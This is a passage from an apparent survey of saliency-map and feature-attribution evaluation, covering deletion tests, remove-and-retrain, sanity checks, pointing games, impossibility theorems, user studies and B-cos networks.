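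Schinagl and colleagues trained a network to produce maps with low deletion and high insertion scores. Its maps averaged 0.138 on deletion and 0.611 on insertion, and three more rounds of optimisation on each test picture improved these to about 0.12 and 0.65. They ranked regions instead of single pixels during training, because a map optimised pixel by pixel could exploit quirks of the classifier. A good score can therefore come from finding the pixels whose removal most reduces the classifier's confidence, even if the classifier did not rely on them in the intact picture. Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are only proxies for explanation quality.

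### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, adapted the idea to text. Take the words that a map ranks highest and let p be the model's probability for its original answer:

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without those words)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(those words alone)

Suppose a model is 95% sure that a film review is positive. Without the word "superb" it is 55% sure, and with "superb" alone it is 90% sure. Comprehensiveness is the drop in confidence when the word is removed, here 0.40, and sufficiency is the drop when only that word is kept, here 0.05. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are both good, though low sufficiency is easy to misread as a bad result. To avoid depending on one cut-off, DeYoung and colleagues average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words.

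They also asked people to mark the words that supported each answer, so they could measure plausibility on the same texts. These are the results for film reviews:

| Ranking of the words | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

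Attention agreed best with people, but removing the words LIME picked changed the prediction most. On a dataset of sentence pairs, attention scored worse on sufficiency (0.583) than random words did (0.487). DeYoung and colleagues included the random ranking because the size of these scores depends on the model. They regarded how to measure faithfulness as an open problem. One difficulty is that the test can cut a review to 1% of its words, and the model is then scored on text that is no longer a review.

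### Retraining after removal

Images have the same problem, since the training data contain no photographs with blacked-out patches. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured its effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in every ImageNet picture with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on intact pictures fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still held most of the information, and the fall to 0.5% came mainly from the unfamiliar damage.

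Removing features without retraining the model can be misleading. Hooker and colleagues showed this with a small artificial dataset in which only 4 of the 16 features mattered. They tested the worst possible ranking, which put those four last, and without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, as if the ranking were good.

Their remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test picture.
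2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered pictures and measure their accuracy on the altered test pictures.

Removing the parts of the input that a good saliency map ranks highest should make accuracy fall quickly, even for a new network trained on the altered images, because the evidence is gone. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets from three collections of photographs and trained five networks on each, or 2,700 in all.

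Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random rankings and usually did worse. They also did no better than a simple edge filter, which does not use the network. SmoothGrad did not help, but two of its variants did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the noisy gradients, and VarGrad uses their variance.

These results are less damaging to the gradient methods than they look, because ROAR trains a new network on the altered pictures rather than testing the original one. If ROAR removes the water that a faithful map of the Waterbirds network highlights, the new network can learn to recognise the bird instead, so accuracy stays high and the map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues recognise that, more generally, accuracy may not fall until every redundant piece of evidence is gone. ROAR is therefore better at measuring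 where a dataset contains information than what one network used.

### Information in the shape of the hole

Retraining also introduces a new error. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map highlights the object, so removing the highlighted pixels leaves a hole on the left for one class and on the right for the other. The retrained network can use the position of the hole to classify the picture, so its accuracy stays high and the good map looks useless.

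Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe this with mutual information. If Y is the class, X′ the altered picture and M the mask that marks the removed pixels, then:

I(Y;X′) = I(Y;X′|M) + I(Y;M) − I(Y;M|X′)

The left side is the information available to the retrained network. The test is supposed to measure only I(Y;X′|M), the information in the remaining pixels. I(Y;M) is the information in the shape of the mask, and I(Y;M|X′) is the information the mask adds when the altered picture is already known. If the removed pixels have a colour that occurs nowhere else, the mask can be recovered from the altered picture, so I(Y;M|X′) is zero and nothing offsets I(Y;M).

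Rong and colleagues address this problem by making the removed pixels hard to detect. They estimate each missing pixel from its neighbours and add a little noise, so that the two mask terms nearly cancel. Their test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), ranks saliency methods similarly whether the most or the least important pixels are removed first, whereas earlier tests often gave contradictory rankings. Retraining made little difference to the results once the pixels were filled in this way, so ROAD skips it and saves up to 99% of the computation.

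Both tests can be manipulated. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) altered finished maps without using the network or the data. By the data processing inequality, this cannot add information about the network, yet it often improved the ROAR score. They traced the effect to a bias towards blurry masks and found the same pattern in ROAD. This bias may also help explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which tended to remove whole objects where the other methods removed scattered pixels.

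### Smuggling the answer into the explanation

The location or shape of a removed region can accidentally reveal the class, and a trained explainer can learn to encode the class this way. Some explanation methods train two networks together. A selector receives the whole input and chooses a few pixels, and a predictor predicts the class from only those pixels. If the prediction is correct, the chosen pixels supposedly contain the evidence for the class.

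Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed that a predictor can be accurate on selected pixels even when those pixels don't explain the label. They used L2X, which trains a selector to choose pixels and a predictor to classify the image from them. When the selector chose a single pixel from each picture of a handwritten digit, the predictor was right 96.0% of the time. One pixel out of 784 can't show the shape of a 7, but the selector can recognise the 7 and always choose the same spot for it. The predictor then only has to learn which spot means which digit.

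A selector can also leave out a feature it relied on. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. The blood level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative. The selector can use the troponin level to choose which image to pass on, but leave troponin out of the explanation.

ROAR can't detect such a code because its new network trains on the selector's choices and can learn the code too. Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on pictures with each pixel hidden at random with probability one half. This training prepares EVAL-X for incomplete pictures, but it can't learn the code because the random holes carry no information about the digit.

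| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Random guessing among ten digits would be right about 10% of the time. REAL-X is Jethani and colleagues' own method, which also trains its predictor on images with randomly hidden pixels so that the selecting network can't pass it the label through the choice of pixels. On chest X-rays, where the task was to detect an enlarged heart, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% with the evaluator. Two radiologists ranked four methods' selections on 50 X-rays and put REAL-X first almost every time.

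Hiding about half of the 784 pixels at random leaves between 350 and 435 visible in nearly every training picture. A picture with one visible pixel is therefore very different from the evaluator's training data, just as a blacked-out photograph is very different from an ordinary network's. The 11.4% is still believable, because a single pixel holds little evidence about a digit. Because the evaluator also learned from the true labels in these experiments, it tests whether the chosen pixels contain evidence about the digit, not whether some existing network used that evidence.

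### Four ways to remove part of a breast scan

Transformers allow a cleaner kind of removal because their image patches exchange information only through attention. Setting the attention paid to a patch to zero removes it from the computation without leaving a black square or another unusual colour in its place. The network may still not have been trained on images with missing patches.

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (September 2026) compared attention masking with three ways of filling removed patches. They used 1,022 MRI scans of single breasts, labelled as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion, and kept 116 for testing. Their classifier processes each scan as a series of slices and combines the results in a transformer. They computed saliency maps with seven methods, removed patches in steps of 5% and recorded the area under the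 confidence curve. Two of the fills were a black and a white more extreme than any value in the test scans, and the third was the darkest value in each scan.

These are some of the deletion scores, where lower is better:

| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
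| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient attention rollout adds gradients to ordinary rollout, and HiResCAM is a version of Grad-CAM that does not average the gradients over positions. The tests with black patches and with attention masking used the same maps and network. With black patches, the best method scored 0.346 and random order scored 0.355, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap. With attention masking, the best method scored 0.336 and random order scored 0.512, and the intervals are far apart.

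A network guessing among three classes would have a confidence of about 0.33, so the score of 0.355 in the random row suggests that a few black patches ruined the prediction wherever they were. In that case, every order of removal looks about equally good. With attention masking, the network's confidence stayed high after random patches were removed, so a good map could do better than random removal.

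In Poolpol and colleagues' table, the order of the methods changes little with how the patches are removed, although they conclude that rankings depend strongly on it. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout are the best two in every column, and only their relative order changes. The methods' distance from random order changes most. Published rankings that rely on black patches may therefore still be correct, but a small lead in one may separate methods that are all close to random. A ranking is more convincing if it includes a random order and holds for several kinds of removal.

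Ordinary attention rollout produces the same map for every class, which puts it at a disadvantage against a map made for the class being tested. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, which is worse than ordinary rollout's 0.413. Much of Grad-CAM's lead therefore came from using maps specific to the class being tested.

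The classifier labelled only 57% of the test scans correctly and found only 53% of the malignant cases. Poolpol and colleagues rightly reply that a map should be faithful to a poor model as well as to a good one, but an unsure network's confidence has less room to fall, so the gaps could be quite different for a better classifier. The study also covers just one task and one architecture.

Despite these problems, Su and Luo set removed patches to zero. Schinagl and colleagues average their scores over black, grey and blurred fills, which makes the result less dependent on any one fill but can hide disagreements between them. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) reports deletion and insertion scores with the warning that both tests use inputs the model has never seen.

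### Keeping more words in a language model's prompt

For language models, researchers have tried to soften the removal. Zhixue Zhao and Boxuan Shan proposed a test in 2024 that treats each word's saliency score as the probability of keeping the word and replaces the other words' embeddings with zeros. The test then compares the model's probabilities for the next token with those for the full prompt, using a distance that is 0 when they are identical:

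soft sufficiency = (distance with everything erased − distance with the sampled words kept) / distance with everything erased

If the distance is 0.8 with everything erased and 0.6 with the sampled words kept, the score is 0.25. A higher score is better here, unlike in DeYoung and colleagues' version.

In January 2026, Huang and Chan, in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), pointed out that a method with higher scores on average keeps more words. Its prompts are then closer to the original even if it chose the words badly. They measured this on film reviews with a Llama model of 8 billion parameters:

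| Method | Average number of words kept | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores did better than every method except Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, which kept the second-largest number of words. The results follow the number of words kept so closely that they give little evidence about which method chose the right words.

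Huang and Chan control for this by raising all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that their average equals a target. Suppose a method gives four words scores of 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. The average score is 0.25, so the test keeps one of the four words on average. Taking square roots gives 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which keeps 1.8 words on average without changing how the words rank. Every method can then keep the same expected number of words. They repeat the test for targets from 5% to 95% and report the area under the resulting curve.

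With this control, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both language models in the main experiment, as they should. In the matching test of comprehensiveness, which removes the high-scoring words, random scores still beat several established methods on average. Grad-ELLM came first on both models, but on one it beat random scores by only 0.520 to 0.499. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than about half of the words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the methods rank the most important words badly or the model needs more context to do the task. Equalising the number of words removes one source of error, but the older one remains because zeroed embeddings are still unlike real text.

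## Testing saliency maps against known answers and human use

Researchers can test saliency maps without relying on damaged images by changing the network instead, using images in which they know where the evidence is, or checking whether the maps help people.

### Randomising the network or its labels

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests. The first, which used the junco photograph, replaced the network's parameters with random numbers. Guided backpropagation failed this test, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM.

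In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels among the training pictures and trained a new network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of them. The network could do this only by memorising, and on new pictures it did no better than guessing. A map that explains how pictures relate to their labels should look different for this network than for one trained on the true labels. With handwritten digits, the maps from plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM changed. Guided backpropagation's maps changed too, but they still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer.

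Whether integrated gradients and input times gradient pass the randomisation test depends on how one compares the maps. The bird was still visible in both maps after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers. They measured similarity by rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and near 0 if the orders are unrelated. For the ImageNet network, the correlation fell to zero almost immediately when they used signed scores but stayed well above zero when they ignored the signs.

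For example, suppose three pixels have values of 0, 0.1 and 1, and gradients of 2, −1 and 3. Input times gradient gives them scores of 0, −0.1 and 3. If randomisation changes the gradients to 1, 2 and −2, the scores become 0, 0.2 and −2. This reverses the order of the signed scores, but the order by absolute value stays the same, with the brightest pixel still ranked first. A display that ignores signs may therefore show mostly the input image.

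Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a neural network. They found that some saliency maps looked strikingly similar to this output, and that even a network with one random filter produces gradients that trace edges. This happens because the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active, and that pattern changes at an edge.

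### What the randomisation tests still show

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the results of these checks depend on the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing to highlight except the digit. A trained network and a random one may both respond to it, so their maps could be similar and both correct.

They therefore designed tasks in which the correct maps should differ. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits, then trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. In another task, each picture combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The map for the trained network highlighted the espresso, while the map for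 a random network highlighted both. Guided backpropagation can therefore depend on what a network learned, although the evidence is a set of example maps rather than a measured success rate.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to ranking methods by how much their maps change. Random noise does very well on this ranking because two noisy maps have almost nothing in common. Plain gradients are noisy in deep networks, which may partly explain why they do so well.

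Randomising a network's weights leaves part of its behaviour intact, so a faithful map shouldn't change completely. Many networks have skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of such a network, its class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones. Large values in the earlier layers also tend to keep their influence. If one group of units has values at least ten times as large as those of another group of the same size, random weights give the weaker group the larger positive effect on the next unit at most about 3% of the time. Binder and colleagues also tested maps by blurring the highest-scoring patches. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did better on this test than plain gradients and integrated gradients, although guided backpropagation had done much worse than the latter two under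 randomisation.

Binder and colleagues would keep randomisation as a pass-or-fail test. Passing it is easy, since *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tried that leaves the gradients unmodified responds to randomisation. Failing is more informative, because a map that fails can't show what the network learned, and neither criticism contradicts this. Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for instance, applies it to a transformer designed to be interpretable.

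### Pointing at the right object

The pointing game measures the share of pictures in which a map's highest-scoring pixel falls on the labeled object, which usually means inside a box drawn around it. An energy-based version measures how much of the map's total saliency falls inside the object's outline.

Both versions assume that the network relies on the object. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) show a photograph that a network correctly labelled "train", with a map that highlights the rails below the train. In another picture, wrongly labelled "train", the map highlights lines that look like rails. If the network does recognise trains by their rails, the map is faithful but could lose points for missing the train. Conversely, a map made without running the network, with a bright spot always in the middle,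 would often overlap the object because photographers tend to put objects there. Overlap with an object is therefore evidence of plausibility, but it supports faithfulness only if there is a separate reason to believe that the network uses the object.

The Grid Pointing Game, which Moritz Böhle, Mario Fritz and Bernt Schiele introduced in 2021, joins several pictures of different classes into a grid and measures how much of the positive saliency for one class falls on that class's tile. A map for "curlew" that puts 60% of its positive saliency on the curlew's tile scores 0.6. In a grid of four tiles, an even spread would score 0.25, and a spot in the middle of the grid would score no higher. The network could still find some evidence for "curlew" in another tile, such as one showing a beach. Sukrut Rao, Böhle and Schiele ruled this out in a 2022 version by connecting each class score only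 to its own tile. But even this version doesn't test whether a map is right within the tile, since saliency on the water around the curlew counts as much as saliency on its beak.

FunnyBirds, which Robin Hesse, Simone Schaub-Meyer and Stefan Roth published in 2023, tests saliency maps on individual parts of an object. It uses computer-generated birds with a beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail, any of which can be left out without leaving a hole in the picture. The researchers measure how far the class score falls without each part and compare the drops with the saliency on the parts. If removing the beak, wings and tail lowers the score by 5, 3 and 1, a map that gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 ranks them correctly. The training pictures also include birds with missing parts, so the network is used to such pictures. But the birds are much simpler than real ones, and a method that works on them may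 fail on photographs.

*Needle in a Patched Haystack* (Zimmermann and Boussard, 2025) introduces a dataset and measures for testing whether a map finds the right patches of a document image. Zimmermann and Boussard mainly tested ColPali, a model that finds relevant pages by comparing the words of a question with patches of each page. Users can colour the patches by their similarity to a word, but Zimmermann and Boussard conclude that such maps are fragile and often misleading about where the model found its answer. One likely reason is that attention mixes information between patches before the model compares them with the question, so a patch can match a word printed elsewhere on the page.

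### Thirteen methods on eight networks

The most extensive recent comparison of saliency methods is the August 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, the source of the computing times given earlier. They applied 13 methods to eight image networks: one convolutional network (ResNet-50), one standard vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and six newer designs that change or restrict attention in various ways. They used the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs throughout, with an outline of the object in each, and measured five properties:

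- faithfulness, by altering pixels and comparing the change in output with their saliency
- localisation, with the pointing game
- robustness, by how much a map changes when the picture changes slightly
- complexity, by how concentrated the saliency is
- computing time

The table gives localisation scores for four of the eight networks. In each cell, the first number is the pointing game score with a box, and the second is the share of saliency inside the outline.

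| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.93 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 0.51 | 0.55 / 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.44 | 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.56 / 0.30 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.76 / 0.40 | 0.71 / 0.39 | 0.92 / 0.57 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 / 0.46 | 0.85 / 0.40 | 0.79 / 0.37 | 0.92 / 0.45 |
| Plain gradient | 0.82 / 0.44 | 0.65 / 0.30 | 0.62 / 0.29 | 0.66 / 0.38 |

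A random point falls inside the box about 61% of the time, because the boxes cover more than half of the average picture. Grad-CAM++ is one of the best methods on ResNet-50 but does worse than a random point on ViT-B/16, and both Grad-CAM methods do worse than a random point on EfficientViT-B2. The average rank correlation between the methods' rankings is 0.35 across all pairs of networks, and only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2. A method's success on a convolutional network is therefore weak evidence that it will work on a transformer.

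The box version also barely separates the good methods. On ResNet-50, eight of the 11 methods that apply to it scored at least 0.92. In the outline version, no method put more than 60% of its saliency on the object, while a random map would put 18% there. VarGrad, which had trailed Grad-CAM on several networks in the box version, equalled or beat it on five of the eight networks in the outline version. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that the box had exaggerated Grad-CAM's accuracy. They are probably right, but the outline version also counts the whole map instead of one pixel, so not all of the drop from 1.00 to 0.51 on Swin-B comes from replacing the box with an outline.

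Robustness varied even more. Grad-CAM++ had an instability score of 0.19 on ResNet-50 and 17.2 on ViT-B/16, although a few images with extreme values account for most of the 17.2. Attention rollout was the most stable method on ViT-B/16, with a score of 0.09, but its maps located objects poorly, and they were bound to be stable because they were nearly flat and hardly depended on the image.

The main faithfulness measure did not distinguish between the methods. Every average was between −0.07 and 0.09, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and a statistical test found no evidence that any method differed from the others. Nishankar and colleagues altered only 20 random sets of pixels per picture, so a more thorough version might find differences. The benchmark provides much more evidence about whether maps find objects than about whether they are faithful.

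The networks also range in size from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so architecture may not be the only cause of the differences. For three networks, every pointing-game score is a multiple of 0.02, which would be very unlikely with 1,000 pictures but is what 50 pictures would produce. Small differences in those scores may therefore be noise. Grad-CAM's failures on EfficientViT are too large to explain as noise, and they appear in both localisation measures.

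### What the impossibility theorems prove

Some questions about a network can't be answered with a saliency map, however well the map is tested. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods with two properties, completeness and linearity, in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Completeness means that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both.

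Two hypothetical models decide on loans using only the applicant's income. The baseline income is 0, and the applicant's income is 2.

| Income | Output of model A | Output of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 (applicant) | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 |

Both outputs rise by 1 between the baseline and the applicant, so completeness requires a score of 1 for income in both models. But a higher income would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B, so nobody can tell from the score which model they have. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs, because a model that uses only income must give income the same score.

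Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such pairs exist for every input and for any two ways the output might respond to changes in a feature near that input. Suppose someone uses the scores to decide whether a model's output is falling. Let sensitivity be the chance of recognising a falling model and specificity the chance of recognising a rising one, each for the model on which the test does worst. Then:

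specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If the test recognises every falling model at least 80% of the time, it recognises some rising models at most 20% of the time, which is no better than guessing "falling" at random 80% of the time.

The theorem assumes that the inputs can vary continuously, that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes being considered, and that the model could be any function made of a few straight pieces. Ordinary neural networks can represent such functions. The result describes the worst case, however, and training might rarely produce a misleading pair. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, using each method to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every case.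 Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. However, the image tests treated each pixel as a feature, and people who read saliency maps usually care about larger regions.

All these methods still recover the behaviour of a linear model. For a small enough change in the input, the plain gradient gives the right answer (+1 for model A and −1 for model B). For larger changes, one can run the model on many altered inputs. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and the question is whether a change of up to 5% in one feature can move the output by more than 1%. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, five random trials detect such an effect at least 92% of the time and never raise a false alarm. For ten features that can change together, a similar guarantee takes about 20,000 trials, because the number of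 trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues advise deciding on the question first and then choosing a method that answers it.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete, meaning that it puts every pair of features in order. The program Lean has checked the proof. Suppose curved beaks and brown wings nearly always occur together. One trained network may rely on the beak and an equally accurate one on the wings. A ranking must then change between the networks, be wrong about one of them, or leave the two features tied.

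### Whether the maps help people

A saliency map's results on these tests don't establish whether it helps people. In the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a poor classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 students who had studied machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the classifier before seeing the maps, and three did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The maps helped, but the classifier had one obvious flaw of a kind that a map can highlight, and the study had no comparison group that looked at the predictions a second time without maps.

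Alqaraawi and colleagues asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 new pictures. Before each prediction, participants saw 12 similar examples with the network's answers, and half the participants also saw LRP maps of the examples. Those who saw the maps predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't (p = 0.045).

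This is a small gain from a low starting point. The network reported the animal in ten of the 14 pictures, so someone who always answered yes would have been right 71% of the time. Across both groups, participants correctly predicted the network's answer for 79.4% of the pictures in which it correctly found the animal, but for only 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of the animals it missed. The explanations would therefore have given little help to people who wanted to anticipate errors, although the study was not designed to compare these kinds of picture.

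The maps did change what people noticed. In the group with maps, 83.9% of the features that participants thought the network used were parts of the animal or things close to it, such as legs or a saddle, compared with 54.6% in the group without maps. The group without maps more often mentioned the background or the colours. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that maps may distract people from properties such as contrast and lighting, which can affect the output but have no particular location to highlight.

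In *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*, Schneider (2026) asked whether saliency maps match what people see in paintings. The study used CLIP and seven saliency methods. The 33 participants came from two German universities, and most reported only basic knowledge of art history. They marked the region of a painting that showed a named subject, such as a snake or the Virgin Mary, then ranked the seven maps by how well each matched their marks.

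CLIP Surgery (a method built for CLIP), LeGrad and ScoreCAM ranked among the best, while Grad-CAM and two related methods usually came last. A separate test on two collections of artworks gave a similar order. On the easier collection, boxes drawn from CLIP Surgery's maps overlapped enough with the correct boxes in 52.3% of cases, compared with 26.8% for Grad-CAM.

Participants agreed more on some subjects than on others. Schneider measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if everyone gives the same ranking and 0 if there is no agreement. W was 0.83 for the flowers in a Monet and 0.71 for a snake, but low for "lustful", which has no definite place in a picture. These figures are approximate because many participants left some rankings incomplete, and Schneider estimated the missing parts statistically.

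The study measures plausibility, since participants compared the maps with their own marks, not with CLIP's computations. Their marks were also sometimes wrong. In Botticelli's *Lamentation*, participants often marked two other women as the Virgin Mary, so a map that highlighted only the correct figure would have matched their marks less well.

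## Layers and training methods that improve saliency maps

Some researchers improve saliency maps by changing the network rather than the method used to compute the maps. They replace the network's layers with ones whose effects add up exactly, or change its training so that the maps become clearer. Both approaches can lower accuracy, and the resulting map explains the changed network, not the original one.

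### The B-cos layer

Moritz Böhle, Mario Fritz and Bernt Schiele, who also devised the Grid Pointing Game, introduced B-cos networks in 2022. The weighted sum w · x that an ordinary linear unit computes is large if the input x is large or if it points in the same direction as the weights w. A B-cos unit gives more importance to direction:

output = (w · x) × |cos(x, w)|^(B − 1)

The weight vector w has length 1. The cosine is 1 if the input and the weights point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The designer chooses B, and B = 1 gives an ordinary linear unit.

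Take the weights (1, 0) and two inputs that both have a length of 5:

| Input | w · x | Cosine | Output at B = 1 | Output at B = 1.5 | Output at B = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 3 | 0.6 | 3 | 2.32 | 1.8 |
| (5, 0) | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Raising B lowers a unit's output for inputs that match its weights poorly and leaves it unchanged for an input that matches them exactly. A unit can therefore respond strongly to curved beaks only if its weights resemble the pattern of a curved beak, and a map built from such weights tends to look like the object.

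B-cos networks also receive each pixel as six numbers (its red, green and blue values, and 1 minus each of them), which lets researchers display the maps in colour.

### Why the map adds up exactly

Most layers also add constants called biases. Two linear layers with biases b₁ and b₂ compute:

y = W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = W₂W₁x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

The first term is a weighted sum of the inputs, so each input makes a definite contribution to it. The part in brackets can't be attributed to any input, and a saliency map of the first term leaves it out. Without biases, only the first term remains.

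The same holds for B-cos layers, except that the weights depend on the input. For the input (3, 4) at B = 2, the unit above has effective weights of (0.6, 0), and 0.6 × 3 + 0 × 4 = 1.8. Multiplying the effective weights of all the layers gives a single matrix for the whole network:

y = W(x)x

A pixel's score is its value multiplied by the matching entry of W(x), and the pixel scores add up to the class score. Attention has the same form because, for a given input, it is a weighted average with known weights. Vision transformers also add learned position values to each patch, so the sum is exact only if it includes those values as inputs.

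In *B-cosification*, Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small image network, ResNet-18, with and without biases, using B = 2. Removing the biases greatly improved the saliency maps, raising the Grid Pointing Game score from 47.2% to 87.6%, and did not reduce accuracy on ImageNet, which was 71.2% with biases and 71.5% without.

An ordinary ReLU network without biases also has an exact sum, even though it doesn't use the cosine. In that sum, W(x) is the gradient, but the network's maps are usually hard to read.

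Scores that add up exactly to the output can also miss an input's effect. If we remove the 4 from the input (3, 4), the cosine rises to 1 and the output rises from 1.8 to 3. The B-cos map gives the 4 a score of zero, even though it lowered the output by 1.2. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives 2.95 to the 3 and −1.15 to the 4, which also add up to 1.8. The two methods give different scores because the B-cos map treats W(x) as fixed, although it depends on the input. For the same reason, a B-cos map of a transformer shows how much the beak contributed through attention, but not what made the network attend to the beak.

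B-cos scores can still be more useful in practice. *B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) compared them with input times gradient on a text classifier built from B-cos layers. Removing the words that the B-cos scores ranked highest lowered the classifier's confidence by an average of 59.7 percentage points, while removing those that input times gradient ranked highest lowered it by 44.9 points.

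### Turning up B

Designers set B before training, and a moderate value reduces accuracy on images only slightly. Arya and colleagues report 69.6% accuracy for a standard ResNet-18 and 68.5% for one trained from scratch with B = 2. The Grid Pointing Game score of the W(x)x map rises from 21.4% to 87.4%.

Wang and colleagues varied B in BERT, an older language model often used to classify text. The model had to recognise hate speech in the HateXplain dataset. The researchers measured comprehensiveness, which is the average fall in the model's confidence after removing the highest-ranked words. They also used a text version of the Grid Pointing Game, which joins passages of different classes and measures how much of each class's positive saliency falls on its own passage.

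| Model | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Saliency on the right passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 80.8% | 44.9 | 70.2% |
| B-cos BERT, B = 1 | 78.1% | 57.2 | 70.2% |
| B-cos BERT, B = 1.5 | 78.6% | 59.7 | 77.6% |

The accuracy loss already appears at B = 1, where the cosine has no effect, so it must come from the other changes, such as removing the biases. Raising B to 1.5 improved the maps and slightly raised accuracy.

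Accuracy and comprehensiveness both fell at settings above about 1.5. At high settings, nearly all the saliency goes to a few words, and the other words' scores are too close to zero to rank properly. Wang and colleagues note that earlier experiments on images had not found this decline.

A high B also made the classifier more likely to label texts containing the word "black" as toxic. In the test set, 49% of these texts have the label "toxic". Ordinary BERT predicted that label for 53% of them, while B-cos BERT predicted it for 57% at B = 1.5 and 74% at B = 2.5. The maps may help someone notice that the classifier relies on this word, but the high B made the problem worse.

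### Converting existing image networks

Training a large network from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Arya and colleagues convert networks that are already trained. They delete the biases, set B to 2 and continue training on ImageNet for up to 90 passes through the data. Across the 12 networks they tried, accuracy rose for five, stayed the same for one and fell for six, with changes from +1.9 to −3.6 percentage points.

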